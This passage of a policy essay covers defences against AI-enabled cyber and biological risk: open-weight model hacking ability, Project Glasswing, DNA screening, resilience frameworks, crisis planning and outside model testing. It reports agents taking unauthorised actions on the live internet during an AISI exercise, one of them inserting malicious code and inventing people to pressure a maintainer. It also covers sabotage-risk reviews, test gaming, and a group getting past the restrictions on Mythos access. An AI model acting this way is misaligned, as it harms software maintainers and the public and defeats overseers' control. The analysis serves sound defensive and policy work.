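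Moonshot then tested both versions on turning recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel into working attacks. The version trained on the security material solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the released version solved 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Removing the security material therefore doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model was still far better at hacking than its predecessor. Much of the skill probably comes from programming ability, which no developer wants to remove. Someone with the weights could also try to train the missing skills back in.

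Moonshot says it aims to avoid open releases that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (Baptista, 2026, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*). This rule preserves a gap between closed and open models, but once closed models improve, Moonshot can publish a more dangerous model and still keep its promise. That fits Toner's approach well if defenders use the months they gain.

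### What Project Glasswing achieved

The most ambitious attempt to use an adaptation buffer is Project Glasswing, the programme behind Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations on 7 April 2026. The model could turn software flaws into working attacks, called exploits, without human help. Anthropic wanted these organisations to repair important software before attackers had a similar model.

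Outsiders disagree about how special the model was. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found a jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but a less clear practical gain in discovering them. AISI likewise counts Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 among the largest jumps in hacking ability since it began testing in 2023. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, flatly denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. His denial does not cover the ability to exploit flaws, where Epoch AI found the clearer gain.

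Fasano and colleagues report that Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. By late May, Anthropic estimated that Mythos Preview had found 23,019 flaws in a separate search of open-source programs, including 6,202 of high or critical severity.

By then Anthropic had reported 530 of the high or critical flaws to the software's maintainers, who had fixed only 75, or about 14%. Schneier found the low number suspicious and criticised the company for withholding details. But some delay was normal. By convention, whoever finds a flaw keeps it secret for up to 90 days so that the maintainers can fix it, and many of these reports were only weeks old. The maintainers, some of whom are volunteers, were also receiving many worthless AI-written bug reports, and several asked Anthropic to slow down.

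The public record is too poor to show whether repairs caught up over the summer. VulnCheck, a security company, examined Anthropic's list of findings after five months and reported many discrepancies. Anthropic had updated the list only twice, in bulk, and its dates didn't always show when a finding had been added, which makes it hard to measure how long repairs took. VulnCheck still considers AI tools extremely useful for finding flaws.

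If Z.ai kept to its two-week delay, it released the weights of GLM-5.3 around 28 August, 143 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. For any flaw reported after 30 May, developers would have had less than the customary 90 days to fix it before a comparable model became available for download. Finding flaws had become easy, but people still had to check each report, write and test a repair, and persuade users to install it.

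### When a repair helps the attacker

Open-source projects often publish the code for a security fix before the updated program reaches users, and comparing the old and new code can reveal the flaw to an attacker. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested whether GLM-5.3 could exploit this delay in the Firefox browser.

The model had up to 48 hours for each version of Firefox and could use only information that was public when that version came out. It succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours. A visit to a malicious web page was enough to let the attacker read files on the visitor's computer. Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, but the whole project, including preparation, cost more than $100,000.

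In the same experiment, the model also needed an unpublished flaw to attack the most recent versions of Firefox. Ament and colleagues reported the flaw to Firefox's maker, Mozilla, which repaired it on 27 October. Similar attacks on Google's Chrome failed despite about $100,000 of computing, which suggests that layers of protection still matter, though a better model or better instructions might still succeed.

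Software companies can shorten the delay. Firefox and Chrome already issue updates every week, and Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship. Security Affairs reports that Oracle has moved to monthly security updates and that Microsoft expects its monthly batches of fixes to keep growing. But faster updates help only if customers install them, and a factory may not be able to restart its machines every week.

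The release of GLM-5.3 also tested the gloomier predictions. In early October Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who follows open models closely, argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos itself had become open-weight in April. A wave of critical flaws then emerged, which people in the industry called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his argument but is nervous about it, and he no longer thinks "fine" is quite the right word for an expensive and turbulent change in how people maintain software.

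Public infrastructure has not collapsed, which is real evidence against the most extreme warnings. It is weaker evidence about what would have happened in April, because defenders had nearly five months to prepare before GLM-5.3 came out. Nobody can say how much Glasswing helped, and two months is a short time in which to judge the harm.

### Screening DNA orders

Companies that make DNA to order are one of the best places to stop a biological attack. Their software compares each order with the genetic sequences of dangerous viruses and toxins, and staff investigate any close match. This method can miss a protein that has a similar shape and effect to a dangerous one but a different sequence. AI tools for designing proteins are good at finding such alternatives.

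Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues tested this weakness in a study published in *Science* in October 2025. They used freely available design tools to produce more than 70,000 variants of 72 dangerous proteins, then ran their DNA sequences through four screening programs. The programs could not reliably detect the redesigned versions. The team privately warned suppliers and worked with the software makers on a fix. After the fix, the programs caught, on average, about 97% of the variants that seemed most likely to work.

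The team worked only on computers and made none of the toxins, so nobody knows how many of the variants would have been poisonous. A toxin can't spread from person to person as a virus can. But the case shows what defenders can do when there is no buffer left. The design tools were already public, so restricting them would have come too late. Instead, the team kept the weakness secret until the repair was ready.

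A detection rate of 97% is more useful in screening DNA orders than in software security, because repeated attempts are riskier for the attacker. Someone who tries thousands of ways to break into a computer may lose nothing from the failures, but a customer whose order for toxin DNA is flagged has already given the supplier a name and delivery address, which the supplier can report to the police.

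The larger gap is in how suppliers use the software. In an exercise under FBI oversight, researchers at MIT sent disguised orders for fragments of the 1918 influenza virus to 38 suppliers, and 36 delivered. A fragment is harmless alone, and a supplier may not know what a customer has bought elsewhere. Even perfect software fails if a buyer can choose a supplier that doesn't use it or divide an order among several that do. The White House plan of July 2025 would require federally funded institutions to buy from suppliers that screen. This would give suppliers a commercial reason to screen, but it would not cover privately funded buyers.

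Screening is ready to use and fairly cheap, since it mostly requires software and some staff time. Its value may decline as machines that make DNA on a laboratory bench improve, because their owners won't need to order DNA. Manufacturers would then have to build screening into the machines.

### Masks, clean air and early warning

Screening works only against sequences that somebody has recognised as dangerous. Other defences work in much the same way whatever the pathogen is.

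Good masks are the most readily available of these. Reusable rubber respirators with replaceable filters cost roughly $20 to $40 each, and US workplace rules assume that a properly fitted half-mask cuts the wearer's exposure to a tenth. At $30 apiece, a government could buy one for each of 50 million essential workers for $1.5 billion, before storage and spare filters. The difficult part is making sure that the masks fit and that workers have them before an outbreak and are willing to wear them for weeks.

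Cleaning the air asks less of people. One method uses lamps that emit far-UVC, a form of ultraviolet light that inactivates germs and barely penetrates the skin. In a 2022 experiment, Ewan Eadie and colleagues released bacteria continuously into a room-sized chamber whose ventilation replaced the air three times an hour. Five lamps had the same effect as 184 additional air changes an hour. If v is the normal ventilation rate and u is the effect of the lamps, the share of germs that remains is:

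v / (v + u)

Here that is 3 / 187, or 1.6%, so the lamps removed 98.4% of the airborne bacteria. If the effect is proportional to the number of lamps, one lamp would still remove about 92%. Viruses are often easier to inactivate than the bacteria in this test.

The chamber results don't show how many infections such lamps would prevent in a school, where children also breathe one another's air at close range and mix outside the classroom. Far-UVC also produces some ozone, so rooms need ventilation, and there is less evidence about its long-term effects than its short-term ones. Lamps cost hundreds of dollars or more in 2025, so equipping every public building would be a large construction project. Filters and better ventilation are more familiar and could be introduced sooner. All these measures would also reduce ordinary influenza, so they are good examples of low-regret preparation.

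Detection helps people decide when to use the other defences. Laboratories can sequence all the genetic material in sewage and flag anything new or suspiciously common, so they don't need to know in advance which virus to look for. Pilot programmes already do this, but doing it well is expensive because an early outbreak leaves only tiny traces among the genetic material of ordinary microbes. Cities also need masks to hand out, or a warning will be of little use.

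### Where attack keeps the advantage

Attackers are likely to keep an advantage wherever defenders can't make repairs quickly. A browser company can send an update to hundreds of millions of people within days, but a hospital may depend on a scanner whose software the manufacturer no longer supports. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI, who points out that, unlike a hospital, a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week.

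Open-weight models also help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's models attacked it in July, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can then stop millions. His claim is most plausible for companies with skilled security staff. A small water utility can download the same model but may have nobody who knows how to use it.

Fixes take even longer in biology. In 2020 Moderna designed its coronavirus vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence, but no Western regulator authorised a coronavirus vaccine until about eleven months after the sequence appeared. AI can speed up vaccine design much more than trials, manufacturing and vaccination. Meanwhile, the virus copies itself without further effort from the attacker. An engineered virus that spreads easily would therefore have a large advantage over any defence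 that people start to develop after it appears.

The attacker's difficulties come earlier, in obtaining the materials and doing the laboratory work. The trial with 153 novices suggested that AI has helped less with laboratory work than with written questions. Defenders should therefore make those early steps as hard as possible and have masks and clean air in place before an attack, since they can't count on inventing a cure in time.

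In software, the balance could eventually shift towards defence. Programs have a limited number of serious flaws, AI can test new code before anyone uses it, and one repair can protect every customer. Lawfare argues that governments should plan for a world where anyone can run a Mythos-level model on a computer at their desk, and should focus on securing public and private systems. The hardest systems to protect will be old ones that nobody is paid to maintain. Their owners may have to replace them, disconnect them from the internet or prepare to recover after an attack.

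## Resilience: limiting damage when prevention fails

A hospital that can't replace an old scanner can still prepare for an attack that disables it. The measures that Bengio and colleagues list for cyberattacks illustrate the four parts of resilience. The hospital resists attacks by requiring a second proof of identity at login. It absorbs an attack that gets through by having split its network into separate sections, so that some wards can keep working. It recovers by restoring its records from offline backups, without paying a ransom. Later it adapts, for example by reporting the attack so that others can learn from it.

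Defensive technology such as software patches and DNA screening mostly helps with resisting. The other three depend more on organisation than on invention. For example, someone has to decide who may disconnect the network during an attack.

One organisation's preparations can also fail because of another's weakness. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights still ran late because road and rail delays kept airline staff from getting to work.

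### Avoiding, defending against and remedying harm

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) sorts society's responses to advanced AI by where they act in a sequence of events: a developer creates an AI ability, the ability spreads, someone uses it dangerously, and that use causes an initial harm and, later, wider damage. Developers and regulators can change the AI or limit who gets it. Adaptation means taking the available AI as given and trying to avoid the dangerous use, defend against the initial harm or remedy the wider damage.

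The paper's running example is a criminal who uses AI to write spear-phishing emails, which are fraudulent messages tailored to particular people. The criminal wants to steal secrets from an arms manufacturer and sell them to a foreign state.

To avoid the attack, the company can make its employees' names and contact details harder to find. Governments can also threaten to punish such crimes. Bernardi and colleagues count this threat as avoidance because it deters people before they commit the crime.

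When phishing emails reach a company, training makes staff less likely to fall for them, and software can flag suspicious messages. The company can also let only a few people open its most sensitive files, and only with a colleague's approval.

If the criminal still gets the files, a remedy limits what the buyer can do with them. The company can plant false documents among the real ones so that the buyer can't tell which to trust. The government can also give engineers reasons not to work for the foreign state, which may need their unwritten know-how. The company has to plant the false documents before the theft, so a remedy can take as much advance work as a defence.

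Bernardi and colleagues offer the framework as a way to generate ideas and make no claims about how well particular measures work. The framework suits a distinct attack better than a gradual loss of control, in which institutions hand more and more of their important decisions to AI. For that case, they list as one defence ensuring that AI systems follow people's wishes even where people can't supervise them, which is largely the unsolved problem of alignment. As a remedy, they suggest that government agencies remove harmful AI systems from powerful positions, which works only while the government can still overrule those systems.

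Resilience here means a society's capacity to keep identifying risks, choosing responses and checking the results. This process can be slow, as when societies took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood. Open-weight models, by contrast, now match a new hacking ability roughly six months after it first appears.

### Measuring resilience

A government deciding what to strengthen needs to know where it is weak. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring three things. Vulnerability covers background conditions that make harm more likely or worse, such as poor public health or heavy reliance on digital services. Coping capacity covers what a country can use right after a shock, including emergency services and medical stockpiles. Adaptive capacity covers longer-term measures, such as training more security specialists.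 The data can come from public statistics, questionnaires for officials or expert judgement.

The researchers tried the framework on Australia, using public data on cyber, chemical and biological risks. Australia had 2.5 hospital beds per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 4.6 across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Among businesses with at least ten employees, 30.5% had experienced cyberattacks, while the OECD average was 19.5%. Australia also had no rule requiring suppliers to screen DNA orders.

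Some results were hard to reconcile. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, placed Australia in its top tier for cybersecurity, yet only 15% of Australian government bodies met the required security practices in 2024. Other measures were imprecise. The number of Australian developers on GitHub, a code-sharing website, served as a rough proxy for the number of cybersecurity professionals, although most programmers don't work in security. Claude gave one of the grades, a B- for the national plan for chemical, biological and nuclear emergencies.

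Gandhi and colleagues didn't calculate an overall score, because they had no standard of adequate resilience and no comparable results for other countries. They did find practical weaknesses in areas including medical stockpiles and the government's own cybersecurity. An Australian official could have learned most of this from the original reports, but the framework puts it in one place.

Nobody has yet shown that countries with better results on these indicators suffer less harm from AI. The link is worth checking because many of the Australian health figures came from the Global Health Security Index, which in 2019 ranked the United States first and Britain second. Both then lost far more people per head to COVID-19 than New Zealand, which had ranked much lower.

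*Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) adapted the framework to companies that supply AI agents. Its 16 indicators measure how a company affects other people's resilience. Widespread use of a company's agents in government adds to vulnerability, because more services would fail if the agents did. A way to halt a misbehaving agent adds to coping capacity, and public incident reports add to adaptive capacity.

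As a trial, they searched 21 public Microsoft documents for 306 keywords, reviewed the matches by hand and kept 142 passages. Microsoft's coverage was strongest where resilience also helped to sell its products, as with security tools and controls on what each agent may access. It was weaker on compensating people harmed by agents, disclosing incidents and committing in advance to firm limits. Risk thresholds still produced more relevant passages than any other indicator, so counting mentions alone would have made the company look more committed than it was.

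This method measures what a company discloses, which may differ from what it does. Simons and colleagues leave two important checks to later work: whether different people would classify the same passages the same way, and whether companies that cover more indicators have fewer or milder incidents. Until someone does these checks, the results can suggest questions to ask a company but can't support a ranking.

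### Planning for crises that nobody can predict

An influenza pandemic topped Britain's national risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the plans did not anticipate a virus that people without symptoms could spread. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, conclude that governments should rely less on guessing which crisis will come and more on identifying functions that would be useful in many crises. Suppose an unreleased AI model copies itself to rented cloud computers. Officials can ask who would notice, which agency would take charge and whether it could legally force the cloud company to shut the machines down, without knowing how likely the scenario is. The same legal power might help against criminals who rent computers to run a hacking model.

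The method starts with a varied set of scenarios. Mengesha and colleagues chose four kinds of AI crisis: loss of control, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyber attacks. Within each kind, they varied three yes-or-no features, such as whether anyone intends the harm, which allows up to eight combinations. This variety makes planners less likely to keep imagining the same crisis. In the 2000s, for example, 12 of the US government's 15 national planning scenarios involved terrorism.

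The next step is to list the capabilities a government might need. There are 65, and each combines an action with a target, such as containing a model or cutting off its computing power. For every scenario, raters judge whether each capability is relevant, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether anything else could replace it. They also score its effectiveness and side effects from 1 to 3.

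A government then chooses a rule for setting priorities. A "no-regret" rule favours capabilities that help in many scenarios without serious side effects. A stricter rule includes only those that could change the course of a crisis.

In a pilot, the research team rated 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice. A government could improvise only one of the 13. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of them, so one missing capability might make the whole response fail. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of the rules used.

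Mengesha and colleagues suggest that if this ranking holds up, governments could start work before they agree on their priorities. But the rules agree partly because four of the five require the same minimum effectiveness. Under the stricter rule, mobilising institutions qualified in only 4% of scenarios, while containing AI systems already in use qualified in 32%. A government that worked only on coordination could still be unable to stop the crisis.

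A full assessment would cover 65 capabilities in 28 scenarios, or 1,820 combinations, with several experts rating each. The results would still depend on which scenarios the planners included, since the method weights them equally. The method also doesn't show which governments already have these capabilities or when the others should pay for them.

### Responding to an incident

CNAS would build on existing US emergency arrangements. It wants AI companies and outside experts to help the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) update its incident plans, and it wants AI companies to join a planned centre for sharing threat information. Government, companies and nonprofits would hold regular tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an imagined emergency. After a real incident, a formal review would establish what went wrong. CNAS also wants the government to discuss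 emergency practices with other countries, including adversaries.

CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* describes two exercises on AI security incidents that the agency has held with companies, other federal bodies and international participants. RAND runs "Day After AGI" exercises that simulate a meeting of senior US national security officials during an AI crisis. These discussion-based exercises can expose gaps in a plan, but they don't show that anyone can carry out a shutdown.

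The RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) notes that firefighters can clearly cut the power to a burning building, but it is much less clear that local officials could disconnect a data centre because one customer's AI agent was disrupting nearby infrastructure. The operator might also not know which customer's agent was responsible, and shutting down the whole site could interrupt other essential services. Jackson recommends settling the legal powers in advance and giving operators the tools to stop one system without stopping the rest. Emergency services also need communications that work without AI.

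The easiest step is probably to decide in advance who would be in charge. Mengesha and colleagues recommend naming a lead institution for each kind of crisis and checking its existing contacts with AI developers, suppliers and allied governments. They cite research by Chatham House, a British think tank, which found that governments built such networks during the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry cyberattack and the COVID-19 pandemic, when they already needed them. Researchers have started to treat resilience as a field of its own, and the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) has a separate chapter on research priorities for societal resilience, including incident response.

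### Competing on benefits net of damage

Jackson argues that resilience could help governments win a technological race, though those that mainly want to win may regard it as a distraction. The argument draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who held that some accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another, because small failures combine in ways nobody foresees. If AI agents make such accidents common, a country's long-run success will depend on how much AI's benefits exceed the damage.

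An invented example shows how a slower country could come out ahead. Suppose AI brings each of two countries benefits worth $100 billion a year. The faster country adopts it now and loses $90 billion a year to accidents, misuse and disruption, so it gains $10 billion. The slower one adopts it five years later but has 5% lower losses, the same advantage that Jackson uses in an illustration. It loses $85.5 billion a year and gains $14.5 billion. If a is the faster country's yearly net gain, b is the slower one's and D is the delay, the slower country catches up after:

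t = D × b / (b − a)

That is about 16 years here. After 20 years, the faster country has gained $200 billion in total and the slower one $217.5 billion.

The result depends heavily on how large the losses are.

| Faster country's yearly losses | Its yearly net gain | Slower country's yearly net gain | When the slower country catches up |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $80 billion | $81 billion | After 405 years |
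| $50 billion | $50 billion | $52.5 billion | After 105 years |
| $90 billion | $10 billion | $14.5 billion | After 16 years |
| $102 billion | −$2 billion | $3.1 billion | It is ahead from the start |

A small advantage in resilience matters a great deal if AI's damage nearly cancels its benefits, but very little if the damage is modest. Jackson thinks the incidents so far fit the most favourable of four scenarios, in which the benefits far exceed the damage. In that case, a country would need much more than a 5% advantage in resilience to make up for a late start.

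The example also assumes that yearly benefits and losses stay constant, and that the slower country suffers no damage before it adopts AI, though Jackson expects damage to spread across borders in the worse scenarios. Resilience costs nothing in the example, but if it cost the slower country more than $4.5 billion a year, that country's advantage in the $90 billion case would disappear. Most importantly, the example assumes that the faster country's early gains don't help it grow. If both countries could reinvest their net gains at 8% a year, the slower one would never catch up in the $90 billion case.

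Jackson sets aside extreme outcomes such as human extinction or a lasting monopoly on advanced AI, so the argument can't show that a country should accept second place. But it gives a competitive government a reason to limit the damage from AI, especially since leading countries can do so without slowing down. Jackson notes that the main American and Chinese AI strategies include some risk management, but not as a source of national advantage.

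### Little testing and little money

Bengio and colleagues found that efforts to build resilience to AI are uneven. Plans for responding to cyberattacks are relatively mature, while software for detecting AI-generated content is at an early stage. There is little concrete evidence about how well most measures work against harms from AI, and many of their examples come from older dangers, such as epidemics and ordinary cybercrime. That experience is relevant, but AI could cause several emergencies at once or act faster than existing plans allow.

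The known funding was also small when they wrote in February 2026:

- Britain's AISI had awarded grants of up to £200,000 each, worth up to £4 million altogether, for projects to protect societal systems.
- Microsoft and OpenAI had set up a $2 million Societal Resilience Fund, which supports work such as labelling AI-generated media and educating the public.
- OpenAI had committed $50 million to AI literacy, community innovation and economic opportunity.
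- Anthropic had announced $10 million for research and policy ideas on AI's economic effects.

The OpenAI Foundation had pledged $25 billion, but AI resilience was only one of the causes it would support. OpenAI's Stargate data-centre project involved pledges of $500 billion over four years, 10,000 times the company's $50 million commitment.

These figures leave out much of the relevant spending. A hospital's backup generators also protect it from an AI-assisted cyberattack, but nobody counts their cost as AI funding. The US military research agency DARPA is paying for tools that translate old code into a safer programming language, which would help whether or not an attacker used AI. The true total is therefore higher than the listed figures, though nobody knows by how much. Climate policy has better figures. Bernardi and colleagues cite an OECD estimate that 27% of climate finance goes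 to adaptation.

Companies left to themselves will probably spend too little on protection, because others share the benefits. Jackson adds that a company may see little point in protecting itself if a careless supplier can still bring it down. Governments can counter this with tax credits, purchasing rules or liability for damage. Insurers could also charge careful companies less, but they have few past incidents from which to set prices, and a very large disaster could cost more than they can pay.

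Drills can provide better evidence before a disaster happens. For example, a hospital can disconnect a copy of its records system, time how long its staff take to restore it, and repeat the drill after changing the plan. Governments could pay for such drills at many hospitals and publish the combined results to show which preparations save the most time.

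## How the four measures depend on and obstruct one another

A warning about a dangerous new AI ability usually starts with a test inside an AI company. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) propose that the developer, outside researchers and independent auditors all test the model, and that their results inform decisions about training, release, disclosure and security. If a test before a large training run gives a worrying result, the company might delay the run or train a smaller model. If the worrying result comes before release, the company might start with a few users and admit more as evidence of safety builds up. It would also guard the model more heavily and warn other developers who might repeat the mistake.

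The scheme has no separate component for defence outside the company. Shevlane and colleagues want developers to give outsiders information that helps them reduce the risks, but don't discuss whether a hospital or power company could act on it in time. They mention society's resilience only as one of the things model testing can't measure.

In 2025, OpenAI published test results for Deep Research, a tool that writes research reports. They indicated that the company's models were close to meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Toner took this as the clear forecast that begins an adaptation buffer, the time defenders have before an ability spreads. DNA suppliers and officials in charge of mask stockpiles were among those who would have to use that time, and OpenAI's decisions about its own models could not replace their work.

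### A race with invented numbers

A simple calculation shows how the measures combine. All its numbers are invented. Suppose a model acquires a dangerous hacking ability at month 0, and defenders learn of it at month 4. An open-weight model with the same ability comes out at month 9, and defenders need 8 months to prepare. They have only 5 months, so they fall 3 short. If W is the month of the warning, D is the number of months that defence takes and A is the month when attackers first get the ability, the shortfall is:

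W + D − A

If someone steals the original model and uses it at month 5, A drops from 9 to 5 and the shortfall grows to 7 months. The table shows what happens if defenders also hear sooner or work faster.

| Warning | Time defence takes | No theft (attackers have the ability at month 9) | Theft (attackers have it at month 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 4 | 8 months | 3 months short | 7 months short |
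| Month 1 | 8 months | Just in time | 4 months short |
| Month 4 | 4 months | 1 month to spare | 3 months short |
| Month 1 | 4 months | 4 months to spare | Just in time |

In the worst case, defenders are 7 months late. An earlier warning alone would still leave them 4 months late, and faster defence or better security alone would leave them 3 months late. Any two of these improvements together would eliminate the delay. Someone who assessed one improvement alone in the worst case could therefore conclude that it was useless, even though it would be decisive once another was in place.

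The value of security also depends on what other developers do. Preventing the theft gains 4 months here because the open-weight model doesn't arrive until month 9. If it arrived at month 5, preventing the theft would gain nothing. Similarly, persuading open-weight developers to wait until month 15 would achieve little if a thief had the ability at month 5. The timing of tests limits how early a warning can come, since nobody can tell defenders about an ability at month 1 if the developer first tests for it at month 3.

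The calculation assumes defence is worthless until it is complete, but a half-finished repair programme would protect many people. It also treats all attackers alike. A state that stole a model might keep it for spying, while an open release would give the ability to every criminal with enough computing power. Real defenders wouldn't know these dates in advance, and might never learn of the theft. The same security staff might have to deal with several new abilities at once.

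The calculation also assumes that an earlier warning does not affect when attackers get the ability. In practice, something useful is more likely to reach an attacker when a developer warns more people or gives more people access to a model.

### Publication against security

Shevlane and colleagues list several ways publishing test results could do harm. A result may reveal that a new kind of attack is possible, and they recall the remark that the most valuable secret about the nuclear bomb in the 1940s was that it was possible. Other people could train a model on the test questions, or use the testers' methods to bring out the same ability in a similar model. A competitor that saw it was falling behind might cut back on safety to catch up.

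Their suggested compromise is for developers to tell one another promptly about unexpected faults in a model's behaviour, but to report dangerous abilities only above a high threshold and withhold the details until release. This protects secrets but delays warnings. If a company kept a hacking result to itself until release at month 4, defenders in the example above would lose three months that could have been decisive, so the company would need to tell them in confidence before release.

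Confidential review is another way to check claims that a company can't fully publish. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote a report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work. The public version omitted some passages, but METR (2026) reviewed the full text. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), the reviewers saw five passages withheld from the public, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tries to mark the conclusions that depend on private evidence, so readers know which ones they have to take on trust. After a similar review the year before, METR (2025) judged Anthropic's redactions justified on balance.

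A reviewer with this kind of access can challenge the company's evidence as well as confirm its conclusions. In May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about the risks from automated research but found the evidence in the report inadequate. It then reviewed planned changes and expected Anthropic to revise the public text accordingly.

However, the arrangement depends on the company's cooperation. A later Anthropic risk report also contained a redacted incident. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* pointed out that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust had not used its power to demand an outside audit. Confidential review has a good but short record, mostly in cases where the developer invited it.

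### Outside testing against security

Outside testers find more when they have more access to a model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of access. At the lowest, testers send requests to the model and read its answers. At the middle, they also see some of its internal workings, such as the probabilities it gave to different words. At the highest, they can inspect the whole model and retrain it.

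Each level of access also gives a dishonest or careless tester more to leak or misuse. Word probabilities can reveal a model's size and parts of its design. A version that never refuses could help a malicious tester carry out a cyberattack. Testers who work for several developers may carry ideas from one to another.

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), which drew on 39 experts, found that companies restrict evaluators' access because of security concerns, leaving evaluators without information they need. Google supported the project and AI companies took part in it, so it probably takes full account of the companies' concerns. Evaluators are also short of time. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and Britain's AISI had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5.

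Several compromises already exist in other industries. Testers can work through a controlled connection that never transfers the weights, with accounts that expire and a log of everything they do. They can read sensitive documents in a guarded room at the company. A more ambitious idea is the secure enclave, a sealed computing environment where a tester can examine a model but not copy it. Charnock and colleagues think such tools must become more efficient before anyone can rely on them for large computations, and current enclaves require everyone involved to be online at once.

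Testers also need to keep their questions secret, because a developer that sees them in advance can train its model to pass, much as Volkswagen designed cars to pass emissions tests. *Position* (2025), a paper on privacy in outside testing, argues that current arrangements protect evaluators' secrets particularly poorly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) recommends that organisations outside the AI companies keep some tests under strict access controls and continuously write new questions.

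In the summer of 2026, the most serious known failures of outside testing came from the models themselves. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a simulated hacking exercise that the institute ran 122 times with seven models. To learn what a capable attacker could achieve, AISI left internet access open and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In ten of the runs, models took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused.

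Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used, so these figures aren't a clean comparison of the two models.

The activity began on 25 July. AISI noticed it on 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic, and contained it within about an hour. It found no real-world harm, but admitted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented harm. A setup error had made the task appear unsolvable within its limits to some agents, but agents also misbehaved in some runs without that error.

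OpenAI (2026) disclosed another case at the security company Irregular, one of its outside testers. Irregular meant to keep the models offline, but a configuration error connected them to the internet. The test's fictional target happened to have the same name as a real website, and a model broke into the real one.

Testers still need the filters off to measure a model's full ability, so AISI is instead adding live monitoring that can block an action and finer controls on internet access. Testers will have to justify each connection. OpenAI promised to review how its testers isolate models, handle passwords and decide when to stop. These precautions make outside testing slower and more expensive, which is a reason to give testers more than a week.

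### Early access against leaks

Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview, has had some clear benefits. Mozilla used the model to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox. A US official said that the model had also found weaknesses in classified government systems (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*).

But *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) recounts a Bloomberg report that a handful of people in a private chat group got past the restrictions on the day Anthropic announced the model. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed the model's online location from details that had leaked earlier. *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (Cal-CSIC, 2026), a bulletin from California's cybersecurity centre, describes Glasswing as limiting the model to secure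 partner and vendor environments. The group reportedly got in through one of those environments.

David Lindner, a security executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, considered a leak nearly inevitable because thousands of people at about 40 companies probably had access. Simple arithmetic supports this. If each of n people has an independent chance q of causing a leak, the chance of at least one leak is:

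1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If q, each person's chance of causing a leak, is one in a thousand (an invented figure), the chance of a leak is 10% with 100 people and 86% with 2,000. Lindner also concluded that China must already have obtained the model, but offered no evidence except how easily the chat group had got in.

The leak did less damage than a theft of the weights would have. The group could use the model only while it ran on computers that Anthropic or its partners controlled, so Anthropic or a partner could still cut them off. They reportedly had not used it for cyberattacks, and The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reports that Anthropic found no evidence of any effect on its core systems. Anthropic was partly lucky in who the intruders were. On the public evidence, the early access still did more good than the leak did harm.

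In its cybersecurity plan, OpenAI argues against restricting such models to very few partners. It says that attackers won't wait and that existing models already help with many kinds of security work. OpenAI earns money by selling access, but its argument has some merit, because a programme for 40 large companies leaves out most hospitals and water utilities.

Staged access can partly reconcile the two positions, since a leak does less harm the closer it comes to the open-weight release. In the earlier example, a leak at month 1 would give attackers the ability eight months before that release, while a leak at month 8 would give them only a one-month lead. A developer could therefore begin with the few teams that maintain the most widely used software, and admit many more defenders as the release approaches. The timing is hard to judge because nobody knows the release date in advance, and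 waiting too long would leave the later groups no time to use what they found.

### Tight security against public oversight

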